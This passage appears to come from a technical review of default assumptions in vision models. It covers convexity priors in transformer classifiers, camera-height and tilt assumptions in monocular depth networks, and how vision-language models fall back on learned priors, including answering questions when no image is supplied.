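| FlexiViT-B (lowest) | 0.555 | 0.902 |
| Position only | 0.531 | 0.582 |

All 25 classifiers trained on photographs beat the position-only baseline, although FlexiViT-B's did so only narrowly. Models trained to name objects had a weaker convexity preference than those trained to fill in hidden patches or to match images with text.

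BEiT-3-L's 0.730 is high next to the human results for two regions, but the two aren't directly comparable because the model's score is measured over patches, whereas people judged whole regions. If the classifier had marked exactly the convex region in 73% of images and exactly the concave one in the rest, its average overlap with the correct regions would also be 0.73. The reported overlap is 0.593, so the classifier must often have given both sides the same label or divided a single region. The borders in the human displays also had several bulges rather than one smooth curve.

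The classifiers were also overconfident. The study's penalty is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. Always answering "50%" would score 0.693. BEiT-3-L's photograph-trained classifier scored 0.683, and the other 24 scored above 0.693. A classifier that is right 73% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 90% would score about 0.70. The accuracies therefore show which way the classifiers lean, but the probabilities they gave are a poor measure of how strong any prior is.

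### What the gap means

BEiT-3-L's activity contains nearly all the information needed to find the convex side (0.977), but the classifier trained on photographs uses only part of it (0.730).

Suppose each patch's activity carries two signals. The first, the convexity signal, averages +1 on the convex side and −1 on the concave side, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second signal indicates whether a region is surrounded by another, which is a good cue in photographs. In the convexity images both regions reach the edge of the picture, so suppose the second signal is just noise there, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier trained on the convexity images would learn to ignore the second signal and get 97.7% right. A classifier trained on photographs might weight the second signal 1.55 times as heavily as the convexity signal, and it would get 73.0% right from the same activity.

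As with the striped images, only the lower score is evidence about a default. If the researchers had labelled the *concave* side as the figure, training directly on those labels would have produced the same classifier with its weights reversed, and the accuracy would still be 0.977.

The study's abstract says convexity has a strong influence, but its comparison of the two kinds of classifier leads to a more modest conclusion, that convexity is less closely linked to figure and ground than surroundedness is. On images of a shape surrounded by background, BEiT-3-L's classifier trained on photographs scored 0.986, and training directly on such images raised the score only to 0.999.

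Part of the convexity gap could also arise because unfamiliar images shift the activity of all patches in the same direction. The classifier may then call too many patches "ground" even though its weights are fine. Testers could check this by keeping **w** and adjusting only *b* on the convexity images. A large improvement would mean that 0.730 understates what the classifier had learned about convexity. The choice of layer may also hide some of the preference, since the researchers used the layer that worked best on photographs, and in some models later layers showed a stronger preference for the convex side.

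### A dart with a hidden notch

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, tested BEiT, an earlier relative of BEiT-3, without training a classifier. BEiT learned to fill in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed codebook of visual tokens, somewhat like a vocabulary of image pieces. For each hidden patch, it gives every token a score.

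The test used 10,000 computer-generated images of black darts on white, which varied in position, size, orientation and angles. A dart is a four-sided shape like an arrowhead, with a notch in one side. Arnold and Gröbner hid the patches that cover the notch and had BEiT fill them in. Black patches would turn the dart into a triangle, which is convex, while white ones would keep the notch. They report that BEiT reliably chose the triangle, but they don't say how often.

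To find out where this choice comes from, they used a method called logit attribution. Each attention head adds its output to a running total for the patch, and the final total determines the token scores. A head's direct contribution is

(score it adds to black tokens) − (score it adds to white tokens).

Positive numbers favour the triangle and negative ones the notch. Suppose three heads contribute +0.4, +1.6 and −1.0, for a total of +1.0. If BEiT could choose only between one black token and one white token, it would then give black a probability of 73%.

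The running total stayed close to neutral through most of the network and moved clearly toward the triangle only in the last layer, where it also varied much more between images. Arnold and Gröbner infer that small contributions build up until the total favors the triangle. Earlier layers may instead already contain the preference, but in a form that the codebook can't detect.

Two heads stood out. L0H9, in the first layer (layers are numbered from zero), consistently made a small contribution toward the triangle, while L9H6, in the tenth layer, pushed toward the notch. BEiT therefore still had some evidence for a notch, but other contributions outweighed it.

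### Turning one head down

Arnold and Gröbner multiplied the output of individual heads by factors from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1, because a head's contribution to the score doesn't show that the head matters. A factor of 0 removes the head, a factor above 1 strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses it. They then measured whether BEiT's token probabilities were closer to those for an ideal triangle or an ideal dart.

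With L0H9 at its normal strength, the results clustered on the triangle side. When the researchers scaled it by a factor of 0.3, the results moved to the dart side, and in the example shown BEiT drew the notch instead of filling it in. The paper doesn't report what share of the 10,000 images changed, or what happened when the researchers turned L0H9 up. It also gives no results for the other heads they scaled, so it's unclear whether L0H9 is unusual.

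L0H9's direct contribution was too small to explain the size of the effect. In the example above, multiplying the +0.4 head's contribution by 0.3 lowers the total only from 1.0 to 0.72, and black would still have a 67% chance. L0H9 must therefore work mostly by changing what later layers do.

Scaling a head has an advantage over testing by output alone. The image, the question and the rest of the network stay the same, so a change in the answer must come from the altered head. The experiments on lightness illusions needed new training scenes to change a default, and those scenes also changed the image statistics. Scaling a head avoids this problem and takes far less computing than retraining.

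But L0H9 may just be spreading black from the visible parts of the dart into the hidden patches, which is simpler than representing convexity. In the first layer, each patch's numbers describe only that patch, so a head there can't yet work with the outline of a whole shape. If L0H9 only spreads black, turning it down would leave more white, which would look like a notch. The same test on a partly hidden black disc would separate the two explanations. If turning L0H9 down also puts a white hole in the disc, the head spreads colour. Repeating the dart test with white darts on black would show whether the effect is specific to black.

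The dart test is also not quite a test of figure and ground, because the black shape is the natural figure whether it is a triangle or a dart, and only its outline differs. But in the parabola images, both regions are fully visible and the question is which one is in front. A preference for completing convex outlines might be related to a preference for convex figures, but a model could have one without the other.

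Tartaglini and Lepori's *I Walk the Line* (2026) suggests what a fuller version of the experiment would look like. They studied seven transformers and found heads that respond when an outline continues smoothly from one patch to the next. They disabled five of these heads at a time and measured how well a classifier could tell whether two patches belonged to the same object. On images with intact outlines, this often did more specific damage than disabling random heads. Arnold and Gröbner report no such comparison.

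A case that involves a single head may also be unusually simple. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, disabled heads in a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches with pixels instead of tokens, as it completed a broken contour. Disabling the most important head raised the error 17% as much as misaligning the contour did, and disabling the top 32 of 128 heads raised it 96% as much. None of the 16 most important heads for this task were among the 16 most important for accurately drawing the edges of an illusory square. A head that affects darts might therefore have little effect on other convex shapes.

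### Does the classifier or the model hold the preference?

The parabola study measured the combined preference of the model and the classifier. The model supplies the information about shape, but the classifier learned from photographs in which people had marked the objects, and objects tend to be convex. The classifier could have learned from those labels to associate convexity with figures, even if the model makes no such association. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't show how a model uses figure–ground information in other tasks.

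To remove this source of the preference, researchers could train the classifier on photographs in which the object is on the concave side of the border as often as the convex side. If the classifier still favoured convex regions in the parabola images, the preference would probably come from the model rather than the photographs.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found some evidence without training a classifier. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, they looked for the direction in which a masked autoencoder's activity varied most, and in photographs this direction separated objects from backgrounds. They needed labels only to tell which end meant "figure", so the method had little opportunity to learn a preference for convexity from them. In drawings that combined convex and concave shapes, the convex ones were at the figure end. However, the paper shows only three examples, and adding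 a margin around the picture reversed figure and ground in one of them.

BEiT's completions are better evidence that a model can have a preference, since they are its own output. But that preference may not be located in one part of the model. Li, Lin and colleagues gave a masked autoencoder a cross with one arm hidden. The model could either restore the arm, which matches the rest of the shape, or continue the nearby edge in a straight line. They scored its preference from +1 for the arm to −1 for the straight edge.

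They then continued training one copy of the network on natural photographs and another on distorted versions of them, which kept some texture and rough form but broke up the objects. The copy trained on photographs scored +0.83 and the other −0.95, so the training images had reversed the preference. When they combined the encoder from either copy with the decoder from the other, the scores were −0.59 and −0.97, so neither half of the photograph-trained network preserved the preference without the other. Li, Lin and colleagues point out that the mismatched halves may have been incompatible. Each kind of training also used only one run.

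The cross also shows that convexity doesn't always determine the result. The original network restored the arm more often than not, although this adds two inward corners and a preference for convex outlines alone would favour the straight edge.

Combining the two 2026 methods would give a more direct answer for BEiT. A tester could apply the photograph-trained classifier to the parabola images while turning L0H9 down to 0.3, without retraining anything. If the head supplies a general preference for convex figures, accuracy on the parabola images should fall from 0.632 for BEiT-B, or 0.659 for BEiT-L, toward the position-only score of 0.531, while accuracy on photographs stays near 0.98. If accuracy falls equally on both sets of images, turning the head down has probably damaged the model's activity more broadly. If neither score changes, L0H9 affects how BEiT fills in darts but not which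 side of a border its activity marks as the figure.

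## Depth networks and the assumed camera position

A car or robot needs to know how far away a region of an image is, as well as whether it is in front. Monocular depth networks estimate that distance for every pixel of a single image. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, found that four of these networks estimated the distance to a car from its position in the image, did not use its size, and only partly accounted for camera tilt. All four networks are long out of date, but the study is still unusually clear evidence of a default assumption about the camera. Newer benchmarks cover much better models, but one of the most detailed uses a scoring method that can cancel the errors this assumption would cause.

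### Why one image does not fix distance

A photograph of a street looks the same as a photograph of a perfect one-tenth scale model taken from a tenth of the height, apart from the focus. The image shows proportions but not absolute size, so a network needs a real length from somewhere else to estimate depth in metres.

One candidate is the size of a familiar object. If a car is 1.5 m tall and covers 55 pixels, and the lens has a focal length of 720 pixels, the car is 720 × 1.5 / 55 ≈ 20 m away. The other candidate is the height of the camera. On flat ground, with a nearly level camera,

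Z = f·h / (y − y0).

The distance to an object standing on the ground is Z = fh / (y − y0), where Z is measured along the camera's line of sight, f is the focal length in pixels, and h is the camera's height above the ground. The object touches the ground at image row y, and the horizon is at row y0, with rows counted downward. With f = 720, h = 1.65 m and a contact point 60 pixels below the horizon, Z is 19.8 m. The formula works for objects of any size, but it requires the camera's height and tilt.

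If the camera tilts up by about 0.8°, the whole scene slides 10 pixels down the image. The contact point is still 60 pixels below the true horizon, but a model that assumes the old horizon measures 70 pixels and reads 17.0 m. If the camera tilts down instead, the model measures 50 pixels and reads 23.8 m. The error grows quickly with distance:

| True distance | Reading if camera tilts up | Reading if camera tilts down |
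|---|---|---|
| 9.9 m | 9.1 m | 10.8 m |
| 19.8 m | 17.0 m | 23.8 m |
| 39.6 m | 29.7 m | 59.4 m |

### Cars pasted into road scenes

The four networks were MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. One had learned from stereo pairs, two from video and one partly from measured distances. Van Dijk and de Croon tested them on KITTI, a collection of road scenes recorded from a car with fixed cameras.

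They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty places in other images, such as a free lane to the left. They then simulated moving each object away, in steps of a tenth of its original distance, until it was three times as far from the camera. At that distance, a real car appears a third as large, and the point where it touches the ground is a third as far below the horizon. They changed both size and position in one set of images, only position in a second, and only size in a third.

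When both position and size changed, three of the networks estimated the distance well and LKVOLearner overestimated it. When only position changed, the estimates of all four still roughly followed the distance, but were somewhat larger or smaller than before. When only size changed, none of the networks estimated any change in distance.

The small errors on the position-only images do not suggest that the networks were also using size. A car that moves up the picture without shrinking looks too big for its new distance, so a network that relied partly on size should have underestimated that distance. Only Semodepth underestimated it, while MonoDepth, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner slightly overestimated it.

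Ignoring size can be reasonable, because a shrunken car on the same spot of road could be a smaller car at the same distance. Van Dijk and de Croon, however, cite an experiment by Sousa and colleagues in which the apparent size of cubes influenced people's distance judgements, even though the participants did not know the cubes' true sizes and could also see how high the cubes were in the visual field.

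### Does the network notice the tilt?

A network that estimates depth from position in the image could either measure the camera's tilt each time or assume that the tilt is constant. To find out which MonoDepth does, van Dijk and de Croon estimated the horizon's position from its depth maps. On flat ground, 1/Z is zero at the horizon and increases linearly down the image, so they fitted a line to the road's 1/Z values and extended it to zero.

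In unaltered KITTI images, the true horizon, measured with a laser scanner, stayed within about 10 pixels of its usual row. The horizon in MonoDepth's depth estimates moved only 0.60 pixels for each pixel of true movement. This slope may be too low, because any noise in the laser measurements would flatten it.

The second experiment avoided that problem by cropping each image at seven heights, from 30 pixels above centre to 30 below, which imitates tilts of up to 2° or 3°. An earlier preprint by van Dijk and de Croon, which covers only MonoDepth, gives a slope of 0.71 for this test. At that slope, an unexpected 10-pixel shift leaves an error of 2.9 pixels, and the car at 19.8 m appears at 18.9 or 20.8 m, depending on the direction of the shift. The other three networks also underestimated the shift.

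Cropping also changed the estimated distances to obstacles, even though it does not alter how far an obstacle is below the horizon. The networks therefore relied at least partly on the obstacle's position in the frame. Tests of camera roll, a sideways tilt, gave a similar result. On crops rotated by up to 10°, all four networks estimated a road tilt that was in the right direction but too small.

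A slope of 0.71 is consistent with a network that gives 71% of the weight to visible evidence of tilt and 29% to a default horizon. The slope can't be used to locate that default, because the crop test measures each shift from the network's own estimate for the central crop, so the default cancels out, as it does in a lightness match. Plotting the estimated horizon against the true one would show the default, which is the point where the two are equal.

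KITTI's test set could hardly have exposed any of this, because its images come from the same fixed cameras as the training images. The horizon stays near one row, so a network that assumes that row loses little accuracy. The camera's height barely changes, so a network that can measure height has almost no advantage over one that has only learned the usual value.

Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the default comes from the uniform training images or from the design of convolutional networks, which handle a shifted object better than a resized one. They did not establish the cause. Retraining the same networks on images from cameras at many heights and tilts would distinguish between the two explanations.

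### What makes something an obstacle

When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, MonoDepth's depth map showed mostly flat road where the two objects were. If position were all that mattered, the network should have been able to judge the distance to them, as to any other object on the road.

Changing the colours of the images barely affected MonoDepth's accuracy. Its average error was 12.4% of the true distance on unaltered images, 13.0% in greyscale and 12.8% with false colours. The error rose to 24.4% when each type of object was filled with one flat colour, which removed the texture.

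The researchers then removed parts of a car from the image. MonoDepth still detected the car without the area inside its outline, and the bottom and side edges alone produced almost the same shape in the depth map as the whole car. Without the bottom edge, the sides appeared as two separate thin objects.

To test how the bottom edge affects distance estimates, the researchers varied its thickness and brightness on 60 backgrounds. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the estimated distance was, on average, within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a summary from the researchers' university, TU Delft, attributes missed objects to insufficient contrast with the road, but the white-edge result suggests that contrast alone is not enough.

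Cars in KITTI almost always have a dark shadow underneath. When the researchers added one to the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. The network seems to use the shadow as a shortcut, because a dog on the road is an obstacle with or without one. This shortcut can make the network miss an obstacle entirely, whereas the flat-ground assumption produces a wrong distance when it fails.

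### Which pixels a network needs

A different approach is to look for the parts of an image that a depth network depends on. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained a second network to hide as much of each image as possible while keeping the depth map nearly the same. Its training minimised

difference between depth maps + λ × average share of the image kept,

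where a larger λ hides more. On indoor scenes, keeping about 36% of the pixels raised the depth error from 0.555 to 0.758.

The networks needed some edges but not always the strongest ones. In one road scene, the mask kept a guard rail and dropped the bright white line on the road. The masks also kept the interiors of small objects and, in all the KITTI images, the area around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road converge.

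The vanishing point lies on the horizon of a flat road, so a network that relies on pixels there might be using them to estimate the camera's tilt. That would fit the partial correction in the crop test. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is training, which penalises errors in metres, and these are largest for distant points. They also conjecture that the networks recognise objects and use their sizes, but the test with pasted cars contradicts this for the four networks it covered. A mask shows which pixels are enough to reproduce an answer, but finding out what information the network uses from those pixels requires changing them.

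### Flat pictures that look deep

More recent work has tested a different default assumption, that a picture of a scene is the scene itself. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes and about 200,000 images of surfaces that give a false impression of depth, such as street paintings, printed pictures, video screens and mirrors. Most are used for training. The real-world test set has 617 frames from 72 scenes, with distances measured by a laser depth camera, and covers only paintings, pictures and screens.

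Stereo methods compare two images from cameras side by side and measure how far each point shifts between them. Nearer points shift more. The table gives the share of pixels where this shift is wrong by more than 5 pixels. The last two columns come from Booster, an existing dataset with many shiny and transparent objects:

| Method | Flat illusions | Transparent surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
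| Depth Anything V2 (one image) | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| Depth Pro (one image), fitted to true depth | 25% | 40% | 23% |
| VGGT (multi-view) | 37% | 56% | 12% |
| RAFT-Stereo (stereo) | 3% | 47% | 9% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined model | 4% | 36% | 4% |

According to the abstract, illusions fool all three kinds of method. However, the stereo methods did well on flat pictures and failed mainly on glass. The combined model uses a vision-language model to help choose between the stereo and single-image estimates in each region. The comparison may favour some methods, because Yao and colleagues describe training on illusion images before the test but don't say in the main text which methods received it.

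For a single-image network, a well-painted hole is ambiguous because the same image could show a real one. Training images contain far more real holes and streets than convincing paintings of them, so treating the painted scene as real is a sensible default, although it gives the wrong depth for a painting. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) reports the same weakness in single-image methods, using 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes or see-through surfaces.

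Hollow faces would test a more specific default. People see the inside of a mask as a normal, protruding face, even when stereo vision gives clear evidence that it is hollow. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) reviews this illusion and notes that it weakens when the mask is upside down, which suggests an assumption about faces and not just about bulging shapes. There appears to be no published test of current depth networks on hollow faces. An upside-down mask would be an easy control. A model that combines stereo with single-image depth would be especially interesting to test because it could overrule good stereo evidence, as people do.

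### Recent models and moved cameras

According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), the latest general-purpose depth models learn from tens of millions of images. These images come from many cameras, so there is less reason to expect the models to assume one fixed camera height or tilt. But camera changes are still hard for them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these models on computer-generated scenes, changing one aspect at a time.

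Rolling the camera only rotates the scene in the image, but it altered the predicted shape of objects more than changes in lighting did. Across the five models that allowed this comparison, the average inconsistency score was 2.42 for camera roll and 1.44 for lighting. In one rolled image, Depth Pro predicted that the middle of a fish was closest to the camera, when the head was closest. Of all the changes, accuracy was least stable when the focal length changed and the camera moved to keep the object about the same size.

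Tilting and panning the camera seemed less harmful, with the same average error as the lighting changes (1.72). But before scoring, Nugent and colleagues fit each prediction to the object's true depth, and this can hide a default about the camera. On flat ground, a wrong camera height multiplies every distance by the same factor, so rescaling removes the error entirely. If the model misses a horizon shift of δ pixels (positive when the scene moves down), then

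1 / (estimated Z) = 1/Z + δ/(f·h).

The error is the same constant everywhere. For models that output 1/Z, the fitting step can include a constant as well as a scale, which removes this error too. The benchmark is a good test of how well a model estimates an object's shape, but not of how well it estimates the camera's position.

Detectors that place a box around each car in metres don't have this problem. *CHARM3R* (2025) finds that when the camera's height changes, such detectors fail mainly because of errors in depth. Direct depth estimates become too small as the camera rises, as they would if the network still assumed the old height. In the earlier example, if the camera were raised by 0.76 m, a car with the same contact point in the image would be 28.9 m away, but a network that assumed the old height would still estimate 19.8 m.

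The opposite error occurs when software calculates depth from the true camera height and the network's estimate of where the car meets the road. CHARM3R combines both depth estimates so that their errors offset each other. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a longer account of the method, reports average depth errors of at most 0.07 m in a driving simulator for one version. But an average near zero can hide large errors in both directions, and that version's strict detection score fell from 55.7% at the training height to 27.3% with the camera 0.76 m higher and 19.5% with it 0.70 m lower.

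Depth networks for drones cannot assume a fixed camera position. In *DAPM*, Ling, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 42,000 simulated aerial images with continuously varying height, tilt, roll and field of view. The network estimates the camera's position along with depth, calculates how far away flat ground would be at each pixel, and uses the result to refine its depth map. It still uses flat ground as its reference, but a tester can check its estimates of the camera's height and tilt.

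### Lower in the picture means nearer

Vision-language models also use vertical position. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven models which of two objects was closer. The lower object was nearer in 76.3% of the photographed pairs that differed clearly in vertical position, while the larger object was nearer in only 58.1% of the pairs that differed clearly in size. Vertical position influenced eight of the eleven models more than size did.

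When vertical position was misleading in computer-generated scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B judged depth order correctly 42.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% when the cues agreed with the true depth. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct order from the model's internal activity in 99.0% of the misleading cases, and strengthening that signal raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%. The information was available, unlike with a reduced image, so the errors came from how the model used it.

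More recent commercial models have the same problem. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with low reasoning effort, were 10 to 22 percentage points less accurate on photographs where the lower object was farther away. Dan also had the models draw overhead maps of computer-generated scenes and scored the maps from 0, for copying the layout of the picture, to 1, for the true layout. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored about 0 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.60. Opus 5.5's maps only partly corrected for the viewpoint, as MonoDepth's horizon did.

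### When the default is reasonable

For a camera bolted to a car on level roads, assuming a fixed height and tilt is a good way to estimate distance. This method doesn't require knowing an object's size, and small changes in tilt cause only modest errors at short range.

The assumption can fail when an error is dangerous, such as during hard braking. Braking pushes the nose of a car down and tilts the camera with it, so a network that misses the tilt will judge the car in front to be too far away. In the earlier table, the overestimate is 4 m for a car at 19.8 m and nearly 20 m for one at 39.6 m. At 72 km/h, a car covers those extra distances in about 0.2 seconds and 1 second. A road that rises ahead has a similar effect because it lifts the contact point in the image.

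Depth networks can also misjudge the distance to objects whose visible lower edge isn't where they touch the ground. For example, a trailer 19.8 m away may have a lower edge 1.1 m above the road. That edge is only 20 pixels below the horizon in the image, so a network that mistakes it for the contact point will estimate the distance as 59.4 m. Good accuracy on thousands of ordinary cars is weak evidence that a network will handle this case correctly.

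Whether the default is acceptable therefore depends on the vehicle's other sensors. A motion sensor can measure the tilt, and stereo can measure distance without assuming flat ground, although it needs a backup for glass. A manufacturer that moves the same network from a car to a truck should at least retest the network's distance estimates at the new camera height, in metres and without first fitting the predictions to the true depth.

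## Vision-language models given no image

Every probe so far has included an image, even if only a pair of patches. A tester can also ask a vision-language model a question about an image without supplying one. The model's answer is a good predictor of its mistakes on unusual pictures. It is much weaker evidence of what the model assumes about scenes, because it may depend only on which words usually go together.

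### Where an answer can come from

Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the banana in this picture?" but is given no picture. If it names a colour, it may be relying on a learned regularity, such as that bananas are usually yellow, or on the wording of the question. A question like "What is unusual about the banana's colour?", for example, hints that the banana isn't yellow. Otherwise the model is guessing, perhaps out of a response habit.

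In Bayesian terms, removing the image leaves only the prior given the question, p(answer | question). The question is itself evidence. Asking about a banana's colour implies that there is a banana, and people may be more likely to ask when it isn't yellow.

Showing a model a uniform grey image differs from showing it no image, because the model still receives visual input. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a learned conversion step puts the encoder's numbers into the form that the language part of the model uses for words. A grey image still produces these numbers, which carry the information that the picture shows no banana. The correct answer is then "there is no banana", whereas without an image it is "I can't see an image". A grey image might also push answers about colour toward grey. The no-image tests below all withheld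 the image completely, including those in *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which calls this the "Blank condition".

### Models that answer anyway

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on two multiple-choice questions without attaching the images. The first question was which of four things was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 chose a person's arm, and OpenAI's o3 chose a building. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it saw no image and asked for one. On the second question, Claude Opus 4.1 chose "the street" and described buildings and trees.

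These examples show that commercial models of 2025 could invent an image, but not how often they did. The examples used only two questions, and the first asked for a single phrase, which makes a model less likely to say that the image is missing. Some of the other models on the list accept only text. "A person's arm" is also a fairly sensible guess, since many photographs contain one.

Training can encourage this behaviour. The same researchers also trained two models further on questions about images, with the images removed. The models' average scores on ordinary visual benchmarks, with the images included, then rose by about 0.9 points. Scores on knowledge questions rose by about 2 points, while scores on reading text and charts fell slightly. The researchers advise against making this standard practice because a model should notice when an image is missing.

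### Does the image change the answer?

A model that answers without an image may also ignore the image when it has one. Ben-Levi and colleagues call this mirage behaviour, a term from earlier work. To look for it, they had models answer medical and academic questions with and without the image, and labelled each with-image response by comparing it with the no-image response.

They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words in both runs, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, said that it was unsure or couldn't answer. They left out cases where the model answered both times but the responses differed. "Similar words" meant a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the responses' word counts. For example, "yes, there is evidence of pneumonia" has six words, and "yes, there is clear evidence of pneumonia" has those six plus "clear", so their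 similarity is 6/√(6 × 7) ≈ 0.93.

The mirage-like label can be wrong when the correct answer for an image matches the model's default answer. A model that answers "no" to the pneumonia question without an image will also answer "no" if it correctly reads a healthy scan, and it will get the label even though it used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label only roughly indicates whether the model used the image.

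They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image was present. To stop the classifiers from just recognising the topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and kept only questions where some wordings produced a mirage-like response and others did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On radiology questions, the classifiers were right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A classifier that used only the words of the responses got 62% and 59%. Across three benchmarks combined, the classifiers using internal activity got 72% for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 65% and 52% for those using only the words.

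The internal activity predicts the label modestly better than the wording does. Another classifier, which used the difference between the activity with and without the image, reached 97%. But the no-image response helps define the label, so this classifier may only have had to detect that the model had declined to answer.

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, compared the activity in each layer of ten models with and without the image. In the early layers, removing the image changed the activity by about the same amount whether or not the answer changed. In later layers, starting around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the activity changed more when the answer changed. This is partly to be expected, because the last layers prepare the answer and different answers require different activity. Looking only at questions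 with the same answer in both runs would be more informative. A large change in activity would then suggest that the image had confirmed the default, while a small change would suggest that the model had ignored the image.

### The no-image answer as a default

Ma and colleagues take each model's no-image answer as its default and measure how often the model keeps it when the image contradicts it. The models they compared agreed on less than 80% of no-image answers, although earlier benchmarks were built on the assumption that all models have the same defaults. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave pink as the colour of a dolphin.

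Their benchmark has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about unusual but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. Some of the images are photographs and others come from image generators. The correct option is always one that common sense would not suggest. Each model answers first without the image and then with it. The prompt is the same both times and includes an instruction to guess if no image is visible. The prior adherence rate is

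PAR = (wrong no-image answers that the model keeps) / (all wrong no-image answers).

Suppose a model gets 4 of 100 questions right without the images. The test excludes those 4 because their images don't contradict the model's default answers. If, with the images, the model keeps its no-image answer on 30 of the other 96, answers 60 correctly and gives a new wrong answer to 6, its PAR is 31% and its accuracy on those 96 is 62.5%.

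The table gives the results for 8 of the 24 models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's errors that repeat its no-image answer:

| Model | PAR | Accuracy | Errors that repeat the no-image answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% | 81% |
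| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5% | 42.9% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0% | 54.9% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2% | 28.8% | 89% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72.1% | 21.5% | 92% |

If errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, the last column would be about 33%. I find this column more striking than the PAR because it hardly depends on how good the model is. GPT-5.5 makes far fewer errors than the smallest LLaVA model, but when it is wrong, it nearly always gives the answer it would have given without the image.

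Response habits, such as picking the same answer position, could inflate the PAR, but the no-image scores limit by how much. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, this habit gives the right answer a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 got only 39 of the 4,500 questions right without the image, so it can have answered at most about 3.5% of them from habit. The smallest LLaVA model got 381 right, so it could have answered up to about a third of the questions from habit. Changing the order of the options between the two runs would remove this doubt.

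Ma and colleagues conclude that adherence does not improve with scale, but their results mostly contradict this. In five of the six open-weight families, the PAR falls with every increase in size. In the sixth, InternVL3, it falls from 62.8% to 36.8% and then stays level. Their results by category also need checking, because GPT-5.5's rates for the six categories average 19%, well below its overall rate of 26%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

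### How the question format matters

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, got a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They collected 540 images and their original questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Six fairly small open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of these questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions can't be answered from the text alone.

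However, low accuracy without an image is compatible with strong defaults, because it shows that a model's defaults are rarely correct for those questions. The models that Ma and colleagues tested also got only 0.5% to 8.5% of questions right without the image, and they still kept many of their wrong answers once they had it. Singla and colleagues would have to compare their models' answers to each question with and without the image to find out whether the models kept their defaults.

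Format probably explains some of the difference too. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a score of 5% to 9% suggests that most of the original questions had open answers. Consider a question about a value in a chart. From the text alone, a model might give the correct number a probability of 3%, three other numbers 1% each, and spread the rest over hundreds of possibilities. If it answers in proportion to these probabilities, it is right 3% of the time. If the question offers just those four numbers, the probability of the correct one becomes

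3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 50%.

Multiple choice can make a faint preference look like a firm default. Asking Ma and colleagues' questions without the answer options would show how many of the defaults remain. Open questions also make it easier for a model to decline, but an accuracy score counts "I can't see an image" the same as a confident wrong answer, so testers should report how often each model declines.

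### Overriding a default with worked examples

When a model keeps its default, it may be unable to see the relevant detail, or it may see the detail and not use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to separate these explanations by putting worked examples in the prompt. When asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, a model may answer "2". The worked examples showed other animals, some with an unusual number of legs, with the correct counts. If the model answers "3" after seeing these examples, it must already have been able to count the legs.

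They tested leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. Each set of examples contained the possible answers in equal numbers where possible, so a model couldn't improve just by learning which answer was common. The table gives the change in accuracy from no examples to 16:

| Model | Images that contradict the default | Ordinary images |
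|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, the models should have improved on both kinds of image. Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL improved less, and their gains were less concentrated on the unusual images.

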